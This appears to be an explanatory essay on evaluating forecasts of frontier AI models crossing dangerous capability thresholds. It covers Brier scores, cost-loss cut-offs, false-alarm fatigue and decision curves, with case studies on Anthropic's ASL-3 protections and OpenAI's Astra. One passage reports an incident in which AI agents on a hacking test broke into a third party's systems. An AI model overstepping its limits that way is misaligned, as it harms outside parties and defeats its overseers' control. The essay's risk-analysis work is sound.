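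The average Brier score also equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability measures how far the probabilities were from the frequencies that followed, and is 0 here because the forecaster is calibrated. Resolution, here 0.027, measures how well the forecasts sorted models into groups with different crossing rates. Uncertainty is the base-rate forecaster's score, 0.1275. A developer can correct poor reliability by adjusting the probabilities, for example by treating every 20% as 30%, but correcting poor resolution requires better information about the models.

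A forecaster can do well on these counts with weak probabilities. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds describe a forecaster who gives 51% to every event that happens and 49% to every event that doesn't. With a cut-off of 50%, this forecaster is never wrong, but the Brier score is 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. With a cut-off of 20%, a developer would act on every forecast, including those for events that don't happen.

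The Brier Index is a more readable version of the Brier score, calculated as 1 minus the square root of the average Brier score and expressed as a percentage. The paper proposing it calls it strictly proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the average Brier score. A reader questioned this, and the objection is correct for a single forecast, where the square root turns the score back into the absolute difference between probability and outcome, which is not a proper score. The problem fades as the number of forecasts grows, because the square root is taken after averaging, but it could still matter for a forecaster with only two or three resolved crossings.

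The Brier score also depends little on the developer's cut-off. Suppose a model crosses the capability threshold and the cut-off is 20%. Forecasts of 19% and 21% score 0.66 and 0.62, although the first leads to a miss and the second to a hit. Forecasts of 21% and 99% score 0.62 and 0.0001, although both lead the developer to act.

### The forecaster's dilemma

All these measures can mislead if reviewers look only at the models that crossed the threshold. Only hits and misses remain, so the hit rate is the only measure that can still differ between forecasters, and the best strategy is to always warn. The Brier score has the same problem. If a forecaster believes the probability of crossing is q but reports p, the expected score from crossings alone is q(1 − p)², which is lowest, and therefore best, at p = 100% whatever the forecaster believes.

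Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. One of their examples is the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. After a trial over the failure to warn the public, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. In 2015, Italy's Supreme Court upheld the scientists' later acquittal and the official's sentence, which had been reduced to two years. A seismologist who predicted disaster after every tremor would not have faced such a charge.

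The same problem appeared when they compared four statistical models of the US economy from 1985 to 2011. For growth four quarters ahead, a model whose parameters could change over time had a better (lower) CRPS than a simpler one, 0.329 against 0.359. In the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth, the simpler model did better, 0.870 against 0.970. Scoring only the quarters with the highest inflation made all four models look worse at forecasting inflation in the current quarter than a year ahead, which is hard to believe.

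The dilemma is most serious when outcomes are hard to predict. In their simulations, the biased "extremist" scored worse than the honest forecaster even on extreme outcomes, once the honest forecaster had precise enough information. Reviewers can also safely select cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. For example, they can take every model that was given a 60% chance of crossing the threshold and check whether about 60% of them crossed it.

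### People who "saw it coming"

People who predict a surprising event get the attention afterwards, but Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They support this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and forecasts from a *Wall Street Journal* survey of economists. Warwick Business School's *those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* describes Sung Won Sohn, who correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low, after ranking 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two preceding periods.

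Forecasters who use all the available information rarely predict rare events, while those who overreact to a single signal often do. Suppose 10 out of 100 forecasters always predict a crossing. The other 90 are more careful, and 20% of them, or 18 people, predict a crossing when one is coming. Of the 28 people who correctly predict that crossing, 10, or 36%, would have predicted one for any model. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang warns that forecasting awards may go to "a procession of cranks".

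People who predicted fast AI progress have a better defence than Sohn, because their evidence goes beyond a single correct forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The comparison includes forecasts that were too high as well as too low, so it avoids the worst of the dilemma. But 18 months of fast progress would also favour anyone who always predicts fast progress, and the forecasts were not independent tests, because the same acceleration affected many of them.

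A prominent forecaster's full record can look different from the highlights. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), a self-assessment by two of the scenario's writers, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace they expected, a figure they later revised to about 75%. A developer who planned around their dates would have prepared too early. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) found that the technical predictions in an earlier Kokotajlo scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, held up, while most of the political and cultural ones did not. Someone who remembered only the accurate technical predictions might trust his next political forecast too much.

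Selecting only bold predictions creates the opposite gap. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest public predictions" about AI. By September, five had resolved and one had come true, an AI system's gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. All five predicted that something would happen, so the ledger can record hits and false alarms but not misses. Its false alarm ratio of 80% is therefore compatible with Todd's finding that most people expected too little.

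### The case for a yes-or-no record

Despite these problems, a two-by-two table is easy to audit. An outsider needs only the forecast, the cut-off and the resolution for each model, and can recount the results without statistical software. Finley's critics could show that always forecasting "no tornado" would have scored higher than his forecasts because the counts were available, and anyone can repeat their calculation today.

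Yes-or-no forecasts also match the all-or-nothing decision that a threshold triggers. Taggart and colleagues generally favour probabilities but defend yes-or-no forecasts where people need a simple message or a clear trigger for action.

The counts also don't depend on the scale of measurement. Taking logarithms of task lengths before calculating CRPS may change which forecaster ranks first, but a result above the threshold is still above it. One enormous overshoot counts as at most one false alarm, so it can't dominate the record as one did in the measles forecasts.

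These advantages depend on publishing all four counts, including the easily forgotten cases where no crossing was forecast and none happened, and on fixing the cut-off before the results are known. Even then, skill is hard to judge from a handful of crossings. A forecaster who caught two out of three has a hit rate of 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 99%.

The table also can't show whether the cut-off was sensible. At an airport, missing fog can be so harmful that JWGFVR says deliberate over-forecasting may be justified, even with many false alarms. A forecaster who did this would have a poor false alarm ratio but might still be giving the airport the best possible advice.

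## What misses and false alarms cost, and when to act

The right cut-off depends on how bad misses and false alarms are. Meteorologists work it out with the cost-loss model. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the model to a 1922 paper by Ångström. J. C. Thompson set out the rule for weather forecasts in 1952, and Allan Murphy used it in 1977 to compare probability forecasts with yes-or-no forecasts.

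### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that acting costs C, whether or not the model crosses the capability threshold, and that a crossing without protection causes a loss of L:

| | Crossing | No crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Act | C | C |
| Do not act | L | 0 |

If the probability of a crossing is p, not acting costs pL on average, while acting always costs C. Acting is therefore cheaper when pL is greater than C, which means:

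$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

The developer should use the cost ratio, C/L, as the cut-off for acting. If safeguards cost $10 million (C) and an unprotected crossing would cause $100 million of damage (L), the developer should act when the probability of a crossing is above 10%. A false alarm wastes $10 million and a miss costs $90 million more than acting would have, so a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm for this developer.

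The earlier example of 100 forecasts gives an idea of how much the wrong cut-off can cost. Suppose two developers each stand to lose $100 million from every unprotected crossing, but acting costs the first $10 million and the second $50 million. These are their total costs, in millions of dollars:

| Strategy | First developer (cost ratio 10%) | Second developer (cost ratio 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always act | 1,000 | 5,000 |
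| Never act | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Act above 10% | 700 | 2,300 |
| Act above 50% | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Act only on the 15 actual crossings | 150 | 750 |

With a 50% cut-off, the first developer would do only as well as it would by ignoring the forecasts and always acting, even though that cut-off gives the right decision 87% of the time, compared with 69% for the 10% cut-off. The second developer would do better by never acting than by using the first developer's cut-off. Richardson therefore recommends giving users calibrated probabilities and letting each user act when the probability exceeds their own cost ratio.

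Researchers have estimated the cost ratio for only a few real decisions, and most of the estimates are low. Richardson lists 3% for drying raisins, 2–5% for orchard owners, 1–12% for deciding how much fuel to load on an aircraft and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter.

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated or the developer corrects them first. It also assumes that the decision-maker cares only about the average cost over many decisions. That assumption suits a council that grits its roads every winter, but nobody can average the loss from a one-time catastrophe over many decisions. A decision-maker who wants extra protection against the worst outcome can set L above its money value, which lowers the cut-off.

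### When safeguards only partly work

If safeguards avert only a share r of the loss, a developer that acts pays C and still faces the rest of the loss, which is p(1 − r)L on average. Acting is cheaper when:

$$C + p(1-r)L < pL \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{rL}$$

In the $10 million example, safeguards that avert half the loss raise the cut-off from 10% to 20%, and those that avert a fifth raise it to 50%. If they avert less than a tenth, the cut-off exceeds 100%, so they aren't worth buying even when a crossing is certain. The developer then needs a different response, such as holding the model back.

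Cheap safeguards also weaken the case for expensive ones. Suppose classifiers cost $2 million and avert 60% of a $100 million loss, while delaying the release until stronger protections are ready costs $20 million and averts 95%. Compared with doing nothing, the delay is worthwhile if the probability of the loss without safeguards is above 20/95, or 21%. But the classifiers are worthwhile above 2/60, or 3.3%, and the delay averts only another 35% of the loss for an extra $18 million. The developer should therefore choose the delay over the classifiers only above 18/35, or 51%.

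### Acting now or waiting for a better forecast

A developer should sometimes wait even when the probability is above the cut-off. Suppose it forecasts a 20% chance of a crossing, which would cause a $100 million loss, and safeguards that would prevent the whole loss cost $10 million today. In three months, before any crossing could happen, new test results will either raise the forecast to 65% (a one-in-four chance) or lower it to 5%.

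If the safeguards would cost $15 million by then, waiting is better. The developer would spend $15 million in the first case and accept an expected loss of $5 million in the second, which averages $7.5 million. If the late safeguards would cost $40 million, perhaps because they would delay the launch, the average is $13.75 million and the developer should start today. The two choices have the same average cost when late safeguards cost $25 million.

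### What goes into C and L

For a frontier model, the costs fall on several groups of people:

| | Cost | Who mostly bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Acting | Delay | The developer, which loses sales and perhaps its lead, and users who wait for a better model |
| Acting | Blocked legitimate use | Researchers, security teams and other users |
| Acting | Security and monitoring | The developer, which may pass the cost on to customers |
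| Not acting | Higher risk of a catastrophe | The public, including people who never use the model |
| Not acting | Theft of the weights | The developer, which loses its investment, and the public, if the thief removes the safeguards |
| Not acting | Irreversible release | The public, because nobody can recall weights that others have copied |

Security spending appears in a company's accounts, but blocked use is harder to count because it affects many people slightly. Blocking use can also increase the risk that the safeguards are meant to reduce. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would stop some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their systems. If attackers exploit those weaknesses, the safeguards avert less of the loss, so r is lower than it looks.

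A developer that delays a model by mistake can release it a month later, but it can't take back weights it has published. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend a larger margin of safety when the harm is more serious and harder to reverse. They cite the Dutch nuclear industry, which limits the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 people to 1 in 100,000, and of one that kills 100 people to 1 in 10 million, so the permitted probability falls a hundredfold when the death toll rises tenfold. A developer could apply the same principle by multiplying L by 100 whenever the expected deaths rise tenfold.

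### Why the developer and the public may want different cut-offs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that people outside the companies are affected by the benefits and risks of frontier AI but have little ability to scrutinise it. A developer that counts only its own losses can therefore choose a very different cut-off from the one the public would.

Suppose a delay would cost the developer $100 million and its users another $100 million. A catastrophe would cause $20 billion of damage, but the developer would go bankrupt after paying $1 billion. The developer's cut-off for delaying is $100 million divided by $1 billion, or 10%. The public's is $200 million divided by $20 billion, or 1%. If the forecast probability of a catastrophe is 5%, the developer would release the model and the public would want it to wait.

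The developer can also be more cautious than the public and block more than the public would want. Refusing a biologist's legitimate question does the developer almost no harm, though the biologist may lose a day's work, while a scandal over a misused answer could seriously damage the developer.

Competition can raise a developer's cut-off for delay. If a rival is about to release an equally capable model with weaker protections, waiting averts little of the loss, so r is small. Anthropic made a similar argument when it softened its commitment to pause. Koessler and colleagues warn that if every company reasons this way, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

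They would prefer regulators to set the acceptable level of risk, since most of the harm would fall on people outside the companies. Regulators could follow a principle from British safety law, now used in many industries, that requires companies to keep reducing certain risks until the cost of doing so is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. If a regulator took that to mean three times the benefit, a developer would have to act whenever C was less than 3prL, and a cut-off of 12% would fall to 4%.

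### An illustrative calculation

This calculation uses experts' risk estimates and invented costs. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain capabilities. If we treat gaining those capabilities as the crossing, the crossing adds 1.2 percentage points of risk, or 1,200 expected deaths a year. At an assumed $10 million per death, L is $12 billion for one year without protection.

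The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers adopted safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders became mandatory. Together, these measures avert 1.1 of the 1.2 points, so r is 0.92. A developer can't make DNA screening mandatory, so r for its own safeguards is presumably lower.

Suppose the safeguards cost $0.3 billion for the year, including the legitimate work they block, and each month of delay costs another $0.9 billion. The cut-offs are then:

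| Share of the loss averted (r) | No delay (C = $0.3 billion) | One month (C = $1.2 billion) | Three months (C = $3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 2.7% | 11% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 40% | 100% |

A developer that sees a 15% chance of a crossing should adopt any of these safeguards if they involve no delay. It should accept a one-month delay only if the safeguards avert more than two-thirds of the loss, and it should not accept a three-month delay at all.

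These answers depend heavily on the size of the loss. An epidemic that passes 100,000 deaths could go on to kill many more people. If it killed one million, every cut-off in the table would be a tenth as high, and a three-month delay would be worthwhile at 15% even with the weakest safeguards. On the other hand, the experts estimated the effect of language models in general. If other companies already offer the same capabilities, one more model adds much less than 1.2 points, and the cut-offs are higher.

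### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), before determining whether the model needed them. The threshold for requiring ASL-3 resembled Anthropic's current one for known chemical and biological weapons, but also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. The company "could not rule out" that the model needed ASL-3.

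That evidence was enough to require the higher standard under the policy then in force, which covered any model that reached the threshold and any model that Anthropic had not yet shown to be far enough below it. But Anthropic had made its choice before it had this evidence. After releasing Sonnet 3.7 under the ordinary protections, it decided to protect its next most advanced model in advance, so that it would be ready when the safeguards became necessary and could start improving them sooner.

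The protections were a fairly small burden, and Anthropic reported no delay to the release. It used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the model weights. Its classifiers added "moderate" computing costs. Anthropic thought it "inevitable" that the classifiers would wrongly block some requests, but expected this to affect only a narrow range of traffic and offered exemptions to vetted users. It could also remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

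We can roughly bound Anthropic's cut-off from its two decisions. It acted for Opus 4 but not for Sonnet 3.7, so the cut-off was between the probabilities it gave the two models. If it gave Opus 4 a probability of 30% and Sonnet 3.7 one of 3%, for example, the cut-off was between 3% and 30%.

Those bounds assume that acting was equally worthwhile both times, but Anthropic also wanted practice with the safeguards, which was useful even if Opus 4 was below the threshold. If that practice was worth B, the cut-off was (C − B)/(rL), which approaches zero as B approaches C. Even without this benefit, the illustrative calculation gave cut-offs of 2.7% to 10% for safeguards that caused no delay. Acting on "could not rule out" may therefore have been ordinary caution.

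### OpenAI's handling of Astra

OpenAI's decision about Astra was more disruptive. On 7 August 2026, after several days of test results, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical in cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments and limits on network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and evaluation.

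Around the same time, OpenAI also paused some frontier training for a different reason, the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into a third party's systems. The pause lasted two weeks and included some of Astra's training. Astra was not one of those agents, and OpenAI was responding to something that had already happened, so we can't infer its cut-off for a forecast from this pause. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer, restarting a large one on 28 August, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

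That day, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. In tests led by experts, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file. It had also found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over the previous several weeks while it strengthened safeguards. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

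Users still faced restrictions and possible disruption after the release. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It warned that its safeguards could slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones and some not directly related to cybersecurity. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI added that it was monitoring all of the released model's tool use, at "significant compute cost".

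These wrongly blocked tasks are false positives by the safeguards, not a false alarm about Astra crossing the threshold. Astra did cross it, so OpenAI's decision to act was a hit. Astra's users still lose legitimate work, which is why C appears in both columns of the cost-loss table.

OpenAI's actions suggest that it had more than one cut-off, although "cannot rule out", taken literally, implies a low one. Tighter controls on internal work are a fairly small burden and easy to reverse, so they may be justified at a low probability. Delaying a flagship model for several weeks is a much larger burden, and in the illustrative calculation a one-month delay had cut-offs of 11% to 40%. Those figures were for biology and can't be carried over directly, but OpenAI probably thought a crossing was more likely than its wording implied. The later confirmation doesn't prove that its cut-off was right,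 because a delay can be a good decision at a 30% probability of crossing even if the model falls short.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

A low cut-off leads to many false alarms, and critics of precautionary warnings often argue that people will eventually ignore the warnings. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the cost-loss rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 to protect three sheep worth $200 each, the cost ratio is 60/600, or 10%. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. As many as 90% of his warnings could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

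If people respond less as false alarms become more common, the best cut-off for a warning is higher than the cost ratio. In the simplest version of Roulston and Smith's model, all forecast probabilities are equally common and the share of people who respond equals the cut-off, w. The share of events that receive a warning is 1 − w². When acting costs almost nothing, the best cut-off is the one that gives the highest value of:

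$$w\,(1-w^2)$$

The maximum is at 1/√3, or about 58%, close to the 60% that the UK's Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather. When the cost ratio is 1% and people are more tolerant of false alarms, the best cut-off is about 30%, and using it instead of 1% cuts the average cost by more than half. But when high-probability forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the cut-off reduces the average cost by less than 5%.

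Roulston and Smith had to make an assumption about how people respond to false alarms, and studies of real warnings disagree on this. About 75% of US tornado warnings are false alarms, according to Lim, Liu and Egnoto in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). Simmons and Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas of the United States with higher false alarm ratios, even after controlling for factors such as the strength of the tornado and the length of the warning.

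Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done within a month of a real warning. A county's false alarm ratio predicted whether residents took protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. This makes fatigue a less convincing explanation, because people are unlikely to tire of false alarms they haven't noticed.

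Lim and colleagues found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither a county's false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. But the average ratio in their data was almost 90%, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning had been false, so the surveys provide little evidence about what would happen if the ratio rose from 30% to 70%.

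Experiments have not settled the question either. A University of Washington study by LeClerc and Joslyn provided the first evidence that false alarms contribute to people ignoring weather warnings, according to PreventionWeb. But Lim and colleagues cite the same researchers as finding that lowering the false alarm ratio did not significantly improve compliance.

Misses can damage trust too. Lim and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Ripberger and others, in which both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced people's trust in the US National Weather Service and their intention to respond to future warnings. Raising the cut-off would therefore protect trust by reducing false alarms but also damage it by causing more misses.

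The cost-loss rule can include both effects. If a false alarm does T of damage to trust and a miss does M, acting is cheaper when:

$$p > \frac{C+T}{rL+T+M}$$

In the example where C is $10 million, L is $100 million and r is 1, setting T to $5 million raises the cut-off from 10% to 14%. If a miss also does $50 million of damage to trust, the cut-off falls back to just under 10%.

The tornado studies are only a rough guide to AI. Roulston and Smith's reason for a higher cut-off is much weaker for AI, because a developer can apply safeguards without the public's cooperation, whereas households decide for themselves whether to take shelter. Fatigue could still matter if customers switched to less restricted models or officials took the next warning less seriously. False alarms about AI are also harder to recognise, because people can see that no tornado came but can't easily tell whether a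 model could have helped someone build a weapon.

UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) recommends transparency to maintain trust in warnings. Roulston and Smith's version of this is to publish the probability, so that forecasters don't have to guess how many false alarms people will tolerate. OpenAI gave no probability for Astra in August. If the model had turned out below Critical, outsiders could not have told whether the company had taken a reasonable precaution or made a bad forecast.

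## Net benefit and decision curves

The cost-loss rule gives a developer its cut-off, and net benefit uses that cut-off to score a forecaster's record. It is the number of hits minus the number of false alarms, with each false alarm weighted by how much it matters compared with a hit. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, developed the method for medicine and tried it on models that predict whether prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles. Measures of accuracy did not account for what happened to patients once doctors acted on a prediction. A full decision analysis often required extra data, whereas net benefit needs only the forecasts, the outcomes and a cut-off.

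### How the cut-off prices a false alarm

When the probability of a crossing is exactly at the cut-off, p, a developer has no reason to prefer acting over waiting. Let B be the gain from acting on a model that crosses the capability threshold, compared with missing the crossing. Let H be the harm from acting on a model that falls short. At the cut-off, the expected gain equals the expected harm:

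$$pB = (1-p)H \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{H}{B} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With a cut-off of 10%, a false alarm does one-ninth as much harm as a hit does good. With a cut-off of 50%, the two are equal. Counting each hit as 1 and averaging over N models gives:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{hits}}{N} - \frac{\text{false alarms}}{N} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Medical papers write "true positives" for hits and "false positives" for false alarms.

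The formula agrees with the cost-loss rule, where a hit saves L − C and a false alarm wastes C. In the earlier example of 100 forecasts, the first developer's 12 hits and 28 false alarms give a net benefit of 0.12 − 0.28/9, or 0.089. Each hit saved the developer $90 million, so the 100 forecasts were worth 0.089 × 100 × $90 million, or $800 million. This equals the difference between the $1,500 million cost of never acting and the $700 million cost of acting on the forecasts.

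In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) compare calculating net benefit to working out the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars, and so must first convert one currency into the other. Net benefit is measured in hits, so a value of 0.089 is as good as catching 8.9 crossings per 100 models with no false alarms.

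### Two forecasters and ten models

Suppose a developer with a cut-off of 10% releases ten models, and two of them cross the threshold. Forecaster C flags five models for safeguards, including both that cross. Forecaster D flags only one, correctly. The developer could also have done without a forecaster and either safeguarded every model or safeguarded none:

| | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct negatives | Accuracy | Net benefit |
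|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster C | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 70% | 0.167 |
| Forecaster D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 90% | 0.100 |
| Always safeguard | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 20% | 0.111 |
| Never safeguard | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 80% | 0 |

D is the most accurate of the four, but the developer would do better to ignore D and safeguard everything. Compared with that policy, following D avoids eight false alarms but causes one miss, which is as bad as nine false alarms.

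*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a simple way to check such results. A forecaster beats "always safeguard" only if the crossing rate among the models they did not flag is below the cut-off. D fails this test because one of the nine models D left unflagged crossed, and that rate, 11%, is just over the cut-off. A forecaster beats "never safeguard" only if the crossing rate among the flagged models is above the cut-off. C passes both tests, since two of the five models C flagged crossed and none of the others did.

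A developer that already safeguards everything may find it easier to count the unnecessary safeguards that a forecaster helps it avoid. This count, per model, is the forecaster's net benefit minus that of "always safeguard", multiplied by (1 − p)/p, which is 9 here. C scores 0.5, or five avoided safeguards over the ten models. D scores −0.1, equivalent to one extra unnecessary safeguard over the ten. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, distinguish this net benefit for the untreated from the usual one for the treated. The two versions give different numbers but rank forecasters in the same order at any one cut-off.

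### Reading a decision curve

Developers have different cut-offs, so Vickers and Elkin plotted net benefit against the cut-off. The result is a decision curve. These are some points on the curves for the ten models, if C and D flag the same models throughout:

| Cut-off | Forecaster C | Forecaster D | Always safeguard | Never safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.184 | 0.100 | 0.158 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.167 | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0 |
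| 20% | 0.125 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.100 | 0.100 | −0.067 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.100 | −0.333 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.100 | 0.100 | −0.600 | 0 |

The best option for a developer is the one whose curve is highest at the developer's cut-off. C catches one more crossing than D but raises three more false alarms. At a cut-off of 25%, a false alarm counts a third as much as a hit, so the two forecasters are level. Above 25%, D is better. The net benefit of "always safeguard" falls to zero at 20%, the base rate, because a developer with a higher cut-off would rather safeguard nothing than everything.

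Flores and colleagues prove that, at a cut-off of 50%, net benefit always ranks forecasters in the same order as accuracy. Anyone who prefers D for its 90% accuracy is therefore implicitly using that cut-off.

When forecasts are probabilities, the cut-off determines which models are flagged. In the example of 100 forecasts, the probabilities were 5%, 20% and 60%. A developer with a cut-off of 3% would act on all of them, which is no better than "always safeguard". At 10%, the forecasts have a net benefit of 0.089, against 0.056 for that baseline. At 30%, the developer acts on only ten models and the net benefit is 0.043, while that of "always safeguard" is far below zero. Above 60%, the developer never acts. These forecasts can therefore help only developers with cut-offs between 5% and 60%.

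Vickers and colleagues work through an invented study of men with a suspicious blood test, 10% of whom have aggressive prostate cancer. A prediction model gives the highest net benefit except at cut-offs below 2% or 3%, where biopsying every man is slightly better. At a cut-off of 10%, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing a cancer. They stop the curve at 20% because they think it unreasonable for a doctor or patient to require a higher risk before agreeing to a biopsy.

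### Where the Brier score picks the wrong test

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, compared the Brier score with net benefit in cases where doctors would know which test they wanted. In one, a surgeon has to decide whether to remove a cancer patient's lymph nodes. The operation is fairly harmless, but the cancer will come back if it has spread to the nodes and the surgeon leaves them in.

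Suppose the cancer has spread in 200 of 1,000 patients. A sensitive test finds 190 of them and wrongly flags 400 others. A specific test finds only 100 but wrongly flags just 40. Assel and colleagues calculated these scores for the tests, for two prediction models and for the two policies that use no test:

| | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit, cut-off 5% | Net benefit, cut-off 10% | Net benefit, cut-off 20% |
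|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific test | 0.117 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| Sensitive test | 0.139 | 0.169 | 0.146 | 0.090 |
| Model that overestimates risk | 0.171 | 0.158 | 0.116 | 0.042 |
| Model that underestimates risk | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Treat everyone | 0.800 | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Treat no one | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The specific test has a better Brier score, but it misses half the patients who need the operation. At cut-offs of 5% and 10%, it is worse than operating on everyone, just as D was worse than safeguarding everything. The model that underestimates risk also has a better Brier score than the one that overestimates it, and treating no one has a better score than treating everyone.

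A yes-or-no test gives no probability, so Assel and colleagues had to assign one to each result. The Brier scores in the table use the actual share of patients with the disease after each result. Treating a positive result as 100% and a negative one as 0% widens the gap between the tests, with the specific test scoring 0.140 and the sensitive one 0.410.

The Brier score can also favor the more sensitive test when avoiding false alarms matters more. For example, 70% of patients might have a disease, but unnecessary treatment is so harmful that doctors should treat only those whose probability of disease is above 80%. A test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity then has a better Brier score than one with those numbers swapped (0.109 against 0.121, where lower is better), but the swapped test has a higher net benefit (0.440 against 0.390).

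Assel and colleagues deliberately looked for scenarios in which the Brier score would fail. They also accept that net benefit agrees with clinical judgement because that judgement is "hardwired" into it through the cut-off. Their two tests tie at a cut-off of 20%, and the more specific test is better above that, so the Brier score would pick the right test for an operation dangerous enough to call for a higher cut-off. They use the Brier score themselves in the early stages of building models, but they object to using it to choose a test for a particular decision. One group, for example, chose models by their Brier scores and recommended them to help doctors set drug doses for fertility treatment.

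### When people disagree about the cut-off

Net benefit depends on the cut-off probability for acting, and people may never agree on one. Vickers and colleagues reply that nobody can act on a forecast without a cut-off anyway. A doctor who doesn't know whether a 40% risk is high or low can't use the prediction, however accurate it is. People also need to agree only on a reasonable range of cut-offs. If one forecaster has the highest net benefit throughout that range, disagreement within it doesn't change which forecaster is best.

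In the earlier example of a delayed release, the developer's cut-off was 10% and the public's was 1%. Both should choose C over D, because C has the higher net benefit at every cut-off below 25%. The difference between cut-offs affects the choice when the curves cross between them. In the illustrative calculation for biological weapons, the cut-off for the most effective safeguards was 11% if they delayed the release by one month and 27% if they delayed it by three. Because the curves cross at 25%, the same developer should rely on C for the one-month delay and D for the three-month delay.

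A decision curve can't be used to choose the cut-off. It only shows which forecasts are useful at a cut-off that doctors and patients have already chosen. Vickers and colleagues describe researchers who made this mistake: they found that a model did best between 30% and 40% and concluded that patients should choose treatment at that level of risk. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* likewise rejects calculating the best cut-off from predictions and outcomes alone. An AI developer could make the same mistake on purpose by choosing its cut-off after seeing the results. For example, if it declared a cut-off of 30%, D's forecasts would look like the best available.

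### What one cut-off leaves out

At a cut-off of 10%, forecasts of 11% and 99% have the same effect on net benefit. If a forecaster believes the probability of a crossing is q, flagging the model changes the expected total, in hits, by:

$$q - (1-q)\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q-p}{1-p}$$

This is positive when q is above the cut-off and negative when it is below, so an honest forecast is always on the right side of the cut-off. Net benefit is therefore a proper scoring rule, but not a strictly proper one, because any other report on the same side scores equally well. At a single cut-off, a difference between the predicted and true probability lowers net benefit only if it puts the forecast on the wrong side, although Assel and colleagues write that any difference does.

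A forecaster scored only at a 10% cut-off could report 100% for every model they believed had a 40% chance of crossing the capability threshold, without lowering their score. Scoring them at higher cut-offs as well can penalize this exaggeration. At 50%, flagging such a model changes the expected total by (0.4 − 0.5)/0.5, or −0.2 hits.

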